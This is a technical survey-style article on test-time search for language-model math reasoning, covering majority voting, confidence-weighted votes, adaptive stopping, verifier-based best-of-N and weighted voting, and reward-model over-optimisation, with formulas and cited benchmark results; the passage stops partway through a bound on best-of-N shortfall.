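# Search at inference time for language-model reasoning: majority voting, step scoring, and tree and graph search compared

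## How a language model's reasoning becomes a search problem

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it writes out its working line by line and ends with an answer, which is often wrong if the problem is hard. One remedy is to use more computation on the problem without changing the model. For example, the model can write sixty solutions, and then a vote can pick the most common answer or a second program can choose the best solution. The second program can also check unfinished solutions and drop the weak ones, and the model then continues the rest. Researchers call this test-time scaling or inference-time search, because test time and inference time are names for the stage at which a trained model answers questions. It sometimes improves accuracy a lot and sometimes hardly at all, and elaborate methods do not reliably beat a plain vote.

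### Sampling and temperature

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Bryn Mawr College's *20 LLMs* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes generation as a loop in which the model computes the probability of the next token from the text so far, then draws one token from that distribution. The new token joins the text and the loop repeats until the model draws the token that marks the end. Because the model draws each token at random from the distribution, separate runs, called samples, can give different solutions to the same problem.

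A setting known as the temperature controls how much chance enters. The program divides every score z by the temperature T before it converts scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

Suppose one token scores 1 point higher than the next-highest token. At a temperature of T = 1 it is 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as that token, at T = 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at T = 2 only 1.6 times. As T approaches zero, the model picks the top token every time, and all sixty samples give the same solution. Repeated sampling therefore needs a temperature above zero.

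A higher sampling temperature gives more varied answers, but *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports no consistent link between higher temperature and more problems solved. The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 questions a year. The best temperature varied from question to question. Temperatures performed similarly with few samples and differed only as the count rose towards 1,024. Spreading the samples over several temperatures, instead of keeping them all at the default of 0.6, raised the share of AIME 2025 questions with at least one correct sample by 13.3 percentage points, or four questions out of 30. An experiment at one temperature may therefore understate what a model can solve.

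### The tree of prefixes

Language models do better on multi-step problems when they write intermediate steps before the answer, and the resulting text is a chain of reasoning. A complete chain with a final answer is a solution, and the model that writes it is the generator. A step is a part of the solution that can be scored on its own, usually a line or a paragraph. A prefix is everything from the problem up to some step.

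Suppose a shop sells three pens for £2 and a language model is asked the price of twelve. One solution starts with "twelve pens make four groups of three" and reaches £8. Another starts with "one pen costs about £0.67", multiplies by twelve and reaches £8.04. The model computes each new token from all the text before it, so the rounding in the first line affects the steps that follow. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this as the weakness of writing a single chain, because it leaves little room to recover from an early error. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering, do go back and correct errors, but they do so later in the same chain.

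Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the alternatives as a tree in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. The root is the problem, each node is a prefix, a node's children extend its prefix by one step, and each leaf is a finished solution. The tree exists only implicitly in the generator's probabilities, and no computer builds all of it. Even three possible continuations at each of ten steps would give 59,049 leaves, and a real generator has far more than three. An ordinary sample is one random walk from the root to a leaf, and the probability of reaching a given leaf is the product of the token probabilities along the way.

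Search methods differ in where on this tree they make their choices. Majority voting samples many leaves and returns the most frequent final answer. Best-of-N samples N leaves and returns the one with the highest score from a verifier. A verifier is anything that scores a solution or prefix, whether a trained model, a prompted model or a program. Both methods choose only among complete solutions. Beam search chooses after every step, keeping a fixed number of the best-scored prefixes and extending only those. Tree search also chooses among inner nodes, but it can return to a branch it left earlier. Graph search lets separate branches merge.

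Choosing at inner nodes can save work, because a search that recognises a bad first line need not generate twenty endings to it. It also carries a risk that voting does not. As Hariri and colleagues point out, once a search has discarded every prefix that leads to a right leaf, later computation cannot recover one. The result therefore depends on the scores. If a search commits to one prefix and returns a single completion of it, the ideal score is the continuation value, which is the chance that the generator reaches the right answer from that prefix. "One pen costs about £0.67" has a lower continuation value than "four groups of three", though not zero, since the generator might still switch to exact fractions. In practice, methods have to estimate these values, and they do so with varying success.

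The size of a node is a design choice too. Wei and colleagues find that a node can be a single step, a longer partial chain, or an entire solution, in which case each edge is a rewrite. Small nodes let a search react sooner, but they increase the number of branches and the compute required.

### Producing a right solution and recognising it

Every method on the tree must generate a correct solution and return that one rather than another. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call the first requirement coverage and the second precision. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) likewise separates generation, which determines the available solutions, from verification, which determines which of them the user receives.

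Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is right. Researchers often write it as pass@N. If each sample for a given problem is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if p is 5% and N is 64, (1 − p)^N is about 0.04, so at least one sample is right about 96% of the time.

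On average, only three of the 64 solutions are right, so picking one at random gives a right answer 5% of the time, the same as with a single sample. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, writes the accuracy of the returned answer as the chance that the pool contains a right solution, multiplied by the chance of picking a right one when it does. If the pool contains a right solution 96% of the time and a verifier picks one in half of those cases, accuracy is 48%. An exact checker, a formal test such as a proof assistant, raises accuracy to the full 96%, but few tasks have one.

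Applying the formula to a whole benchmark requires care because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator is right 10% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, as before, but 64 samples per problem cover only 50% of the benchmark, because more samples don't help on the other half. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using the average success rate in the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, and that real coverage falls further below this bound the more the problems differ in difficulty. The independence assumption held up well in the paper's data, where five separate runs of 256 samples gave each problem the same success rate up to sampling noise.

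To avoid reporting a lucky draw, Brown and colleagues generate a large pool of N solutions per problem, count the C that are correct, and calculate the chance that k solutions drawn at random from the pool include at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − (N − C choose k) ÷ (N choose k), where (N choose k) is the number of ways to select k solutions from N. Coverage at k samples is the average of this chance over problems.

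The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the returned answer. It measures how much a perfect verifier could improve accuracy without more samples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantity the generation-verification gap.

### Benchmarks and measured gaps

Three sets of math problems recur alongside AIME. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains harder competition problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 of the MATH problems. Each problem has a short final answer, so a program can grade it against a key. Researchers need that key to compute coverage, but a user with a new problem does not have one.

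Results on GSM8K and MATH with models from before 2025 still show how a method works, but they are weak evidence of whether it helps a current model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, already got 93% on GSM8K with one sample in the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, which leaves little room for search to improve accuracy.

The selection gap appears in both old and new experiments. The table also includes one from outside ordinary contest mathematics, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), which used a score-weighted vote to choose the answer.

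| Generator and problems | Samples | One sample | Returned answer | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 128 MATH problems | 10,000 | 27% | 41.4% | 98.4% | Brown and colleagues; one-sample figure from Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | Bay and Yearick |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 120 contest problems | 80 | 75.6% | 78.3% | 91.7% | Hariri and colleagues |
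| Formal geometry, hard set | 16 | not given | 38.0% | 68.9% | *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* |

The rows differ in problems and sample counts, so their gaps cannot be ranked, but the pattern within each row is clear. For the Qwen model, a reasoning model from 2025, voting over eighty samples gained less than three points over one sample, while a perfect choice from the same eighty would have gained sixteen. More samples do not close the gap by themselves. In the geometry experiment, it grew from 22 points at eight samples to 31 at sixteen. When Brown and colleagues raised the sample count on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the selection method that gained most over that range rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

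A better selector can narrow the gap. On 186 newer contest problems, Hariri and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write 80 solutions to each problem and then score each one without the answer key. The top-scored solution was right on 86.6% of the problems, while coverage was 94.6%.

Coverage is also an imperfect measure, because a solution can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. In the geometry study, a blinded critic model rejected most of the right-answer solutions in an audited subset. Part of a selection gap may therefore consist of lucky answers that a careful verifier should reject.

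### Counting compute

The simplest way to measure compute is to count samples. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) considers this good enough when the same model writes every candidate, the candidates have similar lengths, and scoring takes little compute or the same amount across methods. Those conditions fail easily. When Hariri and colleagues ran the open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b at high effort, 16% of its solutions hit the limit of 81,920 tokens, while none did at low effort, so eighty samples use very different amounts of compute at the two settings.

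Counting tokens fixes the problem of length. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), for instance, adds the tokens that the verifier processes to those that the generator writes. But a token costs more in a large model than in a small one, which is why many comparisons use FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb, which *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) applies to generator and verifier together, puts the cost at 2 × parameters × tokens. (Brown and colleagues add a term that grows with the length of the text.)

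One pairing in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* has a generator with 3 billion parameters and a verifier with 7 billion. At two operations per parameter per token, generating a 1,000-token solution takes 6 trillion operations and verifying it in one pass takes 14 trillion, so a comparison that counted only the generator would omit most of the computation. The paper also tests replacing the verifier with a 19-million-parameter probe, which adds less than 1% to the generator's computation. If a verifier scores ten 100-token steps and starts again from the beginning each time, it processes 5,500 tokens instead of the 1,000 in a single pass.

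Some studies count verifier calls separately for this reason. Best-of-64 needs 64 calls, whereas comparing every pair among 64 solutions needs 2,016. Surveying earlier work, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that beating majority voting with verifiers takes 10 to 128 times as much compute per question.

Emadi uses invented numbers to show how the choice of verifier affects accuracy under a fixed budget of 12 units. Generating a solution uses 1 unit, and each solution is right 20% of the time. A verifier that uses 0.1 units per solution leaves room for ten solutions, and at least one of them is right 89% of the time. When a right solution exists, this verifier picks one 65% of the time, so the returned answer is right 58% of the time. A better verifier that uses 0.8 units per solution leaves room for only six, which lowers the chance of having a right solution to 74%. But it picks a right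 one 95% of the time when one exists, so the returned answer is right 70% of the time.

Unlike these measures, waiting time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. With enough hardware, sixty-four independent samples can run at once, and the user waits about as long as the longest one takes. A beam search with the same number of tokens has to pause after every step for the scores that determine what to extend. Hariri and colleagues therefore report latency separately from the single budget that their protocol for fair comparison uses for generation and scoring.

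## Majority voting over independent solutions

Majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer, is the simplest way to use extra samples because it needs no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as self-consistency. One of its examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. PaLM-540B, a Google model, answered 40 at temperature zero because it subtracted only the first 20 miles. Two sampled solutions reached 25, one by subtracting 20 and 15 from 60, the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while wrong ones tend to give different answers.

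In the original procedure, the prompt contains a few worked examples, the generator samples m solutions at a temperature above zero, and a parser extracts the final answer a_i from each. The vote then returns

answer = the a that maximises Σ 1(a_i = a), summed over i = 1 to m

where 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if solution i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise. The reasoning plays no part in the count. The name is slightly loose, since the winner needs more votes than any other answer but not more than half.

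Voting over 40 solutions per problem raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single solution at temperature zero. UL2-20B, the weakest of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples gave most of the gain. These improvements are large, but the models are now very old, and the Qwen reasoning model in the previous section gained less than three points from 80 votes.

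### The limit of voting

Suppose a problem has only two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. With an odd number of samples n, the vote is right when more than half of them are:

P(vote is right) = Σ (n choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j = (n + 1)/2 to n

For p = 0.6 and five samples, the chances of exactly three, four and five right solutions are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the chance that most are right is 68%. For p = 0.4, that chance is 32%, so voting does worse than a single sample, which is right 40% of the time.

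| Problems | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| p = 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| Half at p = 0.8, half at p = 0.4 | 60% | 63% | 58% | 51% |

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when groups judge better than individuals, applies to majority voting. *Odds Law* (2026) states the theorem as a bound. If each sample is correct with probability p above one half, the majority vote over n samples is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). The bound is loose (for p = 0.6 and n = 101 it gives 13%, while the true error rate is 2%), but it shows that the error rate falls exponentially as n grows. If p is below one half, the probability that the vote is correct falls just as fast.

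The last row of the table rises and then falls, although each kind of problem moves in only one direction. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, explains this with an exact formula for the effect of two more votes. Going from 2m + 1 samples to 2m + 3 changes accuracy by

(2m + 1 choose m + 1) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

The last factor determines whether accuracy on a problem rises or falls as samples are added. The middle factor is largest when p is near one half, so accuracy on those problems keeps changing long after it has settled on the others. In the mixed row, about 70% of the eventual gain on the problems at 0.8 has occurred by the fifth sample, but only about 20% of the eventual loss on those at 0.4. A benchmark curve that rises from one sample to five may therefore not keep rising.

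Most problems have many possible answers, so the right one can win with much less than half the votes. If the generator reaches it 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over ten wrong answers at 7% each, voting will select the right answer given enough samples. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result. An answer's probability is the total probability of all the solutions that end in it. As the number of samples n grows, accuracy converges to the share of problems on which the right answer is the most probable one. The expected difference from this limit shrinks exponentially, on the order of c^(−n) for some constant c greater than 1. Accuracy can exceed the limit before settling, as in the mixed row above, where it reaches 63% and then falls towards 50%. With enough samples from the same generator, it settles at the limit even if coverage keeps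 growing.

The number of samples majority voting needs depends on the gap Δ between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong answer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Up to a constant factor, that is 25 samples for a gap of 20 percentage points and 2,500 for a gap of 2 points. It takes this many for the right answer's lead to exceed the random fluctuation in the counts. Best-of-N with a perfect scorer needs only about 1/Δ samples, or 5 and 50 for the same gaps, because the right answer has to appear just once.

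Temperature affects both the accuracy that majority voting converges to and how quickly it converges. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025), raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but raised the accuracy that voting converged to, which was often highest at a temperature near 1.0. With few samples, a lower temperature worked better.

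### How often the most common answer is wrong

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, found that wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems, both for gpt-4.1-mini and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Newer reasoning models do better but fail in the same way. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selector would have fixed fewer than half of the errors.

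Correcting the rest requires new solutions. Ma and Zhang generated eight more attempts per question and replaced the original winner only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model almost never changed the result. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. With a threshold of six out of eight, this corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions without overturning any correct ones. Attempts from a stronger model also helped a weaker one, but no combination was clearly better than using the stronger model alone.

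Pooling votes from several models can still raise the accuracy limit if the models make different mistakes. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) estimates that with unlimited votes on AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B would reach 90.0% and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 73.0%, while a mixture of the two would reach 93.3%, a gain of one question out of 30 over GPT-OSS-20B alone. Mixing was useful but far from reliable in a harder test, which fitted the mixing weights on the 2024 exam and applied them to the 2025 one. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 three-model combinations.

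Majority voting can slightly raise a weak model's average accuracy while making it less accurate on many questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. That count includes losses of any size, and a few gains of up to 66 points outweighed the losses in the average.

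*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in models with a billion parameters or fewer. A five-sample vote replaced a correct temperature-zero answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems. In 80% to 90% of these cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Voting still raised overall accuracy in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%, but that is a difference of only six problems out of 200 in a single run.

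### Weighting votes by the model's confidence

A plain vote counts every solution equally, whatever probability the generator gave it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by that probability, adjusted for the solution's length. With PaLM-540B, the weighted vote scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The adjusted probabilities were so close together that the weights made almost no difference.

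Later methods look at the whole distribution over the vocabulary at each position, not just at the token that the generator drew. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define the self-certainty of a solution as

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σ_i Σ_j log(V × p_ij)

where n is the number of tokens in the solution, V is the size of the vocabulary, and p_ij is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. It is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on a few. It costs almost nothing, since the generator computes these probabilities anyway.

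To turn the scores into votes, the method ranks the N solutions by self-certainty and gives the solution at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^b. Setting b = 0 gives the plain vote, and a very large b returns the top-ranked solution. Suppose the two most certain of five solutions give 12 and the other three give 15. The plain vote returns 15. With b = 1, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so 12 wins 9 to 6.

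The gains over plain voting were small. With 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, plain voting scored 63.4% and the best of the tested exponents scored 64.1%. Choosing by self-certainty alone scored 56.7%. In a separate test by Komiyama and colleagues on AIME 2025, with five samples per question, picking the most self-certain solution did no better than picking at random (75.8% against 76.3%), while plain voting scored 85.4%.

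DeepConf, the method of Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looks for weak passages within a solution. Its confidence at position i is

C_i = −(1/k) Σ log P_i(j), summed over the k most probable tokens

DeepConf measures confidence at each position in a solution by averaging the negative log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens. This average is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other k − 1 are then very unlikely. Averaging confidence over a long solution can hide a brief drop, so DeepConf also averages over smaller parts, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident windows. It discards the less confident solutions and weights the remaining votes by their confidence.

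Discarding low-confidence solutions matters much more than weighting votes by confidence. With 512 samples, weighting by average confidence alone changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Keeping only the top 10% of solutions, ranked by confidence over their last 2,048 tokens, raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, a university-run contest for high-school students. But the same rule lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy there from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident wrong solutions. Keeping the top 90% instead left GPT-OSS-120B's score unchanged.

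Confidence helps a vote only if it separates right from wrong solutions to the same problem, not if it is merely higher on easy problems. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option letter to the next-best one. Over the whole benchmark, right samples showed a very strong preference 5.9 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Among samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. DeepConf's better results come from reasoning models with much longer solutions, which have more places where confidence can drop.

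### Stopping once the answers agree

If the first few samples all agree, drawing sixty more is usually a waste, so several methods choose the number of samples for each problem. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) describes three earlier ones. Adaptive Consistency checks agreement as the answers arrive, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency draws samples in fixed-size batches until the answers in one batch agree well enough, and Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency sets different budgets for easy and hard problems.

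Komiyama and colleagues use a Bayesian rule. After each sample, a program takes the counts of all the answers so far, reserves a little probability for answers that have not yet appeared, and simulates many distributions that could have produced those counts. Let P be the share of simulations in which the current leader really is the generator's most probable answer, and let s be the number of distinct answers so far. The evidence for the leader, known as a Bayes factor, is approximately

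s × P / (1 − P)

With two distinct answers and P = 95%, this is 38. Sampling stops when the factor passes a chosen threshold or the number of samples reaches a maximum. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. The percentage saving was smaller in tokens than in samples, because the rule stops earliest on easy problems, which tend to have short solutions.

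DeepConf can also stop in the middle of a solution. It first completes 16 solutions to the problem and uses them to set a confidence threshold. It abandons any later solution as soon as confidence over a 2,048-token window falls below the threshold, and stops sampling when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, the stricter version cut GPT-OSS-120B's token use by 84.7% compared with a full 512-sample vote, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. It still used about 1.6 million tokens per question.

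These rules use less compute to find the generator's most common answer, but they find it just as quickly when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that agreement among solutions closely tracked accuracy on GSM8K. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on GPQA Diamond, where Bahuguna found that, among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and only 28.6% for Llama-3-8B.

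### Proofs, programs and free text

Voting requires an automatic way to check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for whole numbers and option letters, and manageable for fractions and formulas. But two correct programs or two good summaries can differ in every line. If every sample is unique, each answer gets one vote and the result is no better than a random pick. Attempts to prove a theorem can also differ throughout, but they all end in the same statement, so comparing their conclusions doesn't show which argument is sound.

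Hariri and colleagues show that majority voting is a special case of minimum Bayes risk selection, which returns the candidate with the highest average agreement with all the others. In majority voting, agreement is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Replacing this exact matching with a graded measure of similarity lets the same rule handle free text, but the result depends on the quality of the measure, and two arguments with similar wording may not be equally valid. For long agent tasks, where exact matches are rare, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Soft Self-Consistency, which replaces the vote count with scores based on the model's own probabilities.

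Another approach, universal self-consistency, puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the language model which is most consistent with the rest. It is limited by how much text the model can process and compare. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 87.3% with eight samples to 85.7% with 64, while ordinary voting rose from 89.4% to 91.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it did worse than a single program generated at temperature zero when both used the Llama model, but better when both used the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat the single program for both models, so confidence is more useful on these programming problems than on problems where a plain vote is possible.

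## Choosing among finished solutions with a verifier

Unlike a majority vote, a verifier can select a right answer that comes up less often than a wrong one, if it scores the rare right solution above the common wrong ones. A common verifier for mathematics is an outcome reward model, a language model that reads a problem with a complete solution and outputs a single estimate of the chance that the final answer is right.

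### Training an outcome reward model

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) described an early method for choosing among finished solutions with a verifier. They used models from the GPT-3 family. For this work, they also created GSM8K, a dataset with about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems.

1. Train a generator on human-written solutions, going through the training problems twice. Longer training made its solutions too alike.
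2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model on the labelled solutions to predict the label.

The second model is the verifier. Training reduces the squared difference between its score and the label, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It outputs a score after every token, and this version ended up more accurate than one that scored only the finished solution. Labels are easy to produce because nobody has to read the reasoning, but some are misleading because a solution that reaches the right number through a mistake counts as right.

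At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions per problem and the program returned the one the verifier scored highest. With a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each, this method slightly beat a single temperature-zero solution from a 175-billion-parameter generator. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, assuming two operations per parameter per token, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model.

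The verifier did not help when the training set was small. Pairing a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the argument.

### Best-of-N and weighted voting

Let s_i be the score of solution i and a_i its final answer. Best-of-N returns the answer of the top-scored solution:

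answer = a_k, where k is the i that maximises s_i

Weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer:

answer = the a that maximises Σ s_i × 1(a_i = a), summed over i = 1 to N

If every solution gets the same score, weighted voting is the same as majority voting. Both methods need answers that a program can match, but best-of-N does not.

The rules can disagree. Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to one problem:

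| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Sum of scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 4 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting returns A, weighted voting returns B, and best-of-N returns C. C is the best choice if solutions that score 0.95 are almost always correct. If the verifier occasionally gives a bad solution a very high score, B is safer because it depends on three scores instead of one.

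As a compromise, Cobbe and colleagues also tried letting only the top-scored solutions vote. In the example, C wins if only the top solution votes, B wins if the top three to six vote, and A wins if all eight vote. On GSM8K, letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 solutions, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200.

Wu and colleagues proved a limit for weighted voting similar to the one for plain voting. For each possible answer y to a problem x, take

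Σ π(r, y | x) × s(x, r, y), summed over every chain of reasoning r that ends in y

where π is the probability that the generator writes that solution and s is the solution's score. The sum equals the answer's total probability multiplied by its average score. As samples are added, accuracy converges exponentially fast to the share of problems on which the right answer has the largest sum.

If the generator reaches the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a plain vote picks the wrong one. Weighted voting multiplies each answer's frequency by the average verifier score of its solutions. If the right solutions average 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.3, the products are 0.18 and 0.135, so weighted voting picks the right answer. It does so whenever the right solutions score more than 1.5 times as high on average, because the wrong answer is 1.5 times as common.

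Weighted voting can pick a wrong answer where plain voting would pick the right one, even when the verifier is better than random, meaning that right solutions score higher on average. Suppose the right answer has probability 40% and an average score of 0.5, one wrong answer has 35% and 0.6, and the remaining wrong answers have 25% and 0.1. Right solutions score higher than wrong ones on average (0.5 against 0.39), but probability times average score is 0.20 for the right answer and 0.21 for the leading wrong one, so weighted voting picks the wrong one. Wu and colleagues remark informally that weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting whenever the verifier is better than random. Weighted voting did win consistently in their experiments, but this example shows that the remark does not hold for every problem.

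### When a verifier beats a vote

A verifier can help most on problems where correct solutions are in the minority. Korman (2026) measured this in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. For the verifier, Korman trained a copy of the generator to take a problem and an answer and produce the reasoning that leads to that answer. It scores a solution by the average log-probability of the solution's reasoning given its answer. Training raises this score for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones.

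Korman took 32 solutions per problem and kept only the problems that had both right and wrong ones, since the choice of selector makes no difference on the others. The test used GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

| Problems | Number | Random pick | Majority voting | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right solutions in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
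| Countdown, right solutions in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, right solutions in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, right solutions in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On GSM8K, the verifier solved about 27 more problems than voting in the minority group and about 23 fewer in the majority group. The overall scores were therefore nearly equal, at 76.5% for the verifier and 75.4% for voting, a difference within the noise. The verifier gained 19 points in the minority group and lost 7 in the majority group. At those rates, it breaks even with voting when the minority group makes up 27% of the problems, compared with 30% in this test.

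The Countdown result is much better but less useful. A short program can check a Countdown answer by evaluating the expression, so nobody needs a trained verifier. Korman also points out that an expression reveals much of the reasoning behind it, while the answer to a GSM8K problem is a single number.

Another advantage of scores over votes is that sampling can stop after a single solution. Korman tested a rule that returns the first solution whose score passes a threshold. With about two samples per GSM8K problem, the rule was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a vote that stopped once one answer had a set lead. With about eight samples, the difference was only 0.6 percentage points.

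Many published reward models do not reliably beat even a near-random choice among samples. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested best-of-32 selection with 14 scorers, one of which used only length, on five benchmarks that include MATH and GPQA. In 30 of the 70 combinations, the scorer did worse than a rule that always returned the sample in the same position, such as the seventh, with the position chosen in hindsight. The order of the samples carries no information, so this rule is a random pick with a slight advantage from hindsight.

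### How accuracy falls as samples are added

When Cobbe and colleagues increased the number of solutions per problem, accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter models rose up to about 400 solutions and then declined. They suggested that a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. This is called over-optimisation, where the top score keeps rising while accuracy falls.

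Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on general instructions instead of mathematics. Human ratings are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges. The researchers used its ratings to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, let a proxy select the best of n responses, and checked the selected response with the gold model. The gold score R followed

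R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection shifts the returned responses from the generator's usual ones. It grows slowly, from 3.6 at 100 samples to 5.9 at 1,000 and 10 at 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gold score R peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, R peaks at 1 at about 147 samples and falls to 0.66 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to 1,000 samples, then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

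The same pattern appears on problems with right and wrong answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used a small reward model, OASST, to select among solutions to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of solutions grew, and with 8,192 solutions from Phi-3-Mini it was 5.6% lower than with a single sample.

The paper also proves a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of always returning a right solution. If a single sample is right with probability p, and ε is the verifier's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples, the shortfall is at most on the order of

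exp(−pN) + ε√N

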